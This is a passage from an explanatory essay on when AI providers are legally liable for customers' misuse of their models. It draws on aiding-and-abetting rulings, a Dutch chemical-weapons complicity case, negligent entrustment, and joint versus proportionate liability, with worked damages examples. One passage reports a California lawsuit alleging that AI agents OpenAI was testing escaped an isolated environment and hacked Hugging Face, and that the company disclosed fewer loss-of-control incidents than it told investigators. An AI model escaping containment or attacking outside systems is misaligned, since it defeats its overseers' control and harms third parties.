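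In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), Cisco also asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether an accomplice must share the wrongdoer's purpose or only know about it. The Court left that question out when it agreed to hear the case, so American courts still have no Supreme Court ruling on the question for human rights abuses.

| Case | State of mind required | Help required |
|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | Knowledge, with conscious and culpable participation | Substantial help, normally with the particular attack |
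| *Smith & Wesson* | Intent to make the illegal sales succeed | Active steps, beyond ordinary supply |
| *Cox* | Intent that customers infringe copyright | Encouragement, or a service tailored to infringement |
| *Cisco* | Not decided | No amount is enough under either statute |

A provider that sells the same hosted model to everyone is therefore fairly safe from American claims of aiding and abetting, even if it knows that some customers misuse the model. The speech model's provider was in a weaker position by August than Twitter had been, because it had evidence about one identified customer and one kind of wrong. If a transcript led the police to the second source, the model was also directly connected to his beating.

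But that source would have trouble bringing a claim in an American court. *Cisco* rules out both federal statutes, so he would have to sue under state law and show that the court had jurisdiction and that the state's law applied to a beating abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* reports that the majority suggested the political branches or "other international actors" might provide redress.

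### The Dutch trader who supplied Iraq

Dutch courts took a stricter approach to Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Manufacturers use the chemical in textile dyes and inks, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's forces used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, including in the 1988 attack on Halabja.

In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had taken too long.

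The judges found that van Anraat knew his chemical would be used to make poison gas and that Iraq would use the gas in its war. He did not have to want anyone to die, because Dutch law also treats a person as acting intentionally if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of the result. However, the courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show he knew that the regime intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. His knowledge therefore had to match the crime charged.

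The speech model's provider knew much less in January than van Anraat did. By August it had evidence of the tapping and the first beating but kept supplying the service. Under the Dutch approach, its intention to profit from emergency calls would not necessarily protect it. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that particular managers believed the newspaper's evidence or accepted a considerable chance that it was true. Van Anraat's knowledge was much easier to infer because he sold a bulk ingredient of a weapon to a government at war.

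### Supplying someone known to be dangerous

Under the American rule of negligent entrustment, a person who hands over something, such as a car or a gun, can be liable if they knew or should have known that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously. The supplier does not have to have helped on purpose. The victim also has to show that the dangerous use caused the harm.

A Missouri case shows how important a warning can be. In 2012, Janet Delana called a gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold her daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed a negligent entrustment claim to proceed in 2016, and the shop settled for $2.2 million.

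The federal shield for the gun industry did not block this claim, because it has an exception for sellers who negligently entrust a gun to someone. The shield is much stronger against claims that a gun was badly designed. If firing the gun was a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the only legal cause of the harm. Congress has not passed a comparable shield for AI companies.

Entrustment claims are harder to win against suppliers further up the supply chain. In 2019, the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected one against Bushmaster, which made the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting. Bushmaster had sold the rifle to a distributor, which sold it to a shop, and there was no sign that either would misuse it. The court did let the families sue over Bushmaster's marketing. An AI developer that sells through a careful reseller could have a similar defence, but a developer that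 hosts the model and manages the account deals with the customer directly.

A woman in San Francisco is trying to apply the rule to ChatGPT. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and the company closed it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day. The next day, it told him the ban had been a mistake and restored the account.

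In November, the woman told OpenAI that he was stalking her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it did not contact her again and left his account open. He went on to threaten her, and police arrested him in January 2026. These are allegations, and she has not seen his full chat logs.

The facts resemble the phone call to the gun shop, because the victim named a particular user and described the danger. Her claim is stronger in one respect, because a shop cannot take back a gun but OpenAI could have closed the account at any time. It also has two weaknesses. The traditional rule concerns physical objects and physical injuries, while she complains mainly of distress and damage to her reputation. She also has to show that the account made a difference to the harm. She argues that the user could not have produced so many convincing reports without it,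 and that the model's agreement with his delusions made him more dangerous.

### Other lawsuits against AI companies

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a vendor can become liable for a decision its customers make, although the case is about discrimination, not deliberate misuse. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software without success. He sued Workday, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

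In July 2024, Judge Lin allowed Mobley's claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. He alleged that the employers had handed over part of the hiring decision to Workday, because its software rejected some applicants and recommended others. A spreadsheet that only sorts applications by an employer's own criteria would not take over any of that decision. In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

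The speech model only transcribed calls, so it was more like the spreadsheet. If the provider had instead sold the ministry a system that chose whose calls to tap, the ministry would have delegated part of the wrongful decision, and the provider would have borne more responsibility.

California has sued OpenAI over an incident in which OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer, so it had no customer to share responsibility with. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

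California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

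The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the violations, which could cost it far more.

This case matters for misuse because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety. A provider that advertises careful monitoring of its customers but leaves serious alerts unread could face a similar deception claim, and the state would not have to prove that the provider was an accomplice to anything a customer did.

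California's *AB 316* also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a debt collector tells an AI agent to recover a loan and the agent threatens the borrower, neither the collector nor the agent's provider can defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Each can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other was at fault, so a provider can still blame a customer that deliberately misused its model.

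### What brings a provider closer to liability

A provider takes its greatest legal risk when it tailors a model to a customer's wrongful purpose. Tailoring is one of the two ways to prove intent under *Cox* and makes the help more specific under *Taamneh*. A provider that tuned the speech model on recordings labelled "intercepted journalists" would have helped with that particular surveillance. *Cisco* protects such a provider from two federal claims, but not from every prosecution or lawsuit elsewhere.

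Ignored warnings matter most in negligence cases. A warning is strongest when it names the customer, describes the misuse and comes from someone in a position to know, as Janet Delana's call did. A general report that criminals use chatbots gives a provider much less to act on. The newspaper's July evidence about the ministry was specific. The earlier human rights report covered the ministry's conduct but not its use of the model.

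The provider of a hosted model also takes a legal risk if it keeps serving a customer after learning of the misuse, because it is in effect supplying the model again each day. Under *Cox*, however, continued service was not enough for liability, even after thousands of notices. A court might treat a threat to someone's life more seriously than pirated music, but victims cannot rely on that.

Monitoring could therefore give a provider the knowledge that makes it liable. OpenAI's flag is now central to the stalking case, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that the company would have been safer without it. But avoiding monitoring would not necessarily protect a provider from a negligent entrustment claim, and monitoring can also help its defence. Faegre Drinker notes that the Supreme Court took account of how Cox had responded to notices with warnings, suspensions and terminations.

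The danger comes mainly from finding something serious and doing nothing, but even a diligent provider has some reason to worry. In the earlier monitoring example, a classifier produced 10,000 false flags a day. After a tragedy, a victim's lawyer could point to the one true flag among them and ask why nobody acted on it. Courts can avoid judging the provider in hindsight by asking whether it had a reasonable system for deciding which flags to review and followed it.

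Legislators could also reward monitoring. American copyright law protects internet providers from damages if they meet certain conditions, including a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but objected that the majority's test "dismantles the statutory incentive structure that Congress created", according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). A provider has little reason to meet the conditions if knowing about infringement can never by itself make it liable. Similar protection for AI providers would encourage monitoring only if they faced a real risk of liability without it.

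### From the judgment to the payment

Suppose a court finds both companies liable to an injured person and sets the damages at 1,000,000. It assigns 30% of the responsibility to the provider and 70% to the deployer, which is insolvent and has no insurance.

When the deployer is insolvent, the liability rule determines whether the victim or the provider bears the deployer's share of the loss. Suppose the victim loses 1,000,000, of which the provider's share is 300,000 and the deployer's is 700,000, and the deployer can pay nothing. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects 300,000 from the provider and loses the rest. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from either defendant, so the provider pays 1,000,000 and has a claim for 700,000 that the deployer cannot pay.

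An indemnity clause is a promise to reimburse the other party to a contract. If the deployer has agreed to cover all the provider's losses from misuse, the provider can claim back the full 1,000,000 instead of 700,000. The victim did not sign the contract, so the clause does not affect their claim against the provider.

| Liability rule | Deployer's finances | Indemnity for the provider | Victim receives | Provider's final cost | Deployer's final cost |
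|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | Insolvent | No | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Proportionate | Insolvent | Yes | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Joint | Insolvent | No | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Joint | Insolvent | Yes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Either | Solvent | No | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Either | Solvent | Yes | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The indemnity is worth 300,000 to the provider if the deployer can pay in full, and nothing if it can't pay at all. If creditors received 10% of what they were owed in the deployer's bankruptcy, the provider under joint liability would recover 70,000 without the indemnity and 100,000 with it. A foreign ministry that is immune from suit would leave the victim in much the same position as an insolvent company would.

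Some places combine the two rules. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only proportionately liable for pain and suffering. If 400,000 of the 1,000,000 were for economic losses and 600,000 for pain and suffering, the provider would owe all of the first sum and 30% of the second, or 580,000 in total. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly liable and cannot exclude their liability to the victim by contract.

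Proportionate liability has a particular problem when the misuse was deliberate. A jury that compares a careless provider with a deployer that set out to hurt someone may assign nearly all the responsibility to the deployer. If the provider's share were only 5%, the victim could collect only that share of the damages from it, even if its main failure was doing nothing to stop this deployer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on apportioning liability, a summary of the law that courts often follow, makes a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share too.

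Providers can reasonably object that joint liability makes the company with the most money pay for someone else's crime. It may also lead providers to refuse small or unfamiliar customers who could not reimburse them. But the provider could have vetted the deployer, required insurance or refused the sale, and the injured person could do none of these. Joint liability is therefore fairer where a court has found that the provider ignored a specific danger. It is harder to defend where the provider's fault was minor and had little to do with the deployer's crime.

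Insurance would help with careless deployers, but insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law forbids them to cover it. A provider could ask a high-risk customer for a deposit or a bank guarantee, which it could still draw on if the customer became insolvent. A guarantee of 500,000 would reduce the provider's final cost under joint liability from 1,000,000 to 500,000. Under proportionate liability, the guarantee would help the victim only if its terms let the victim claim on it directly.
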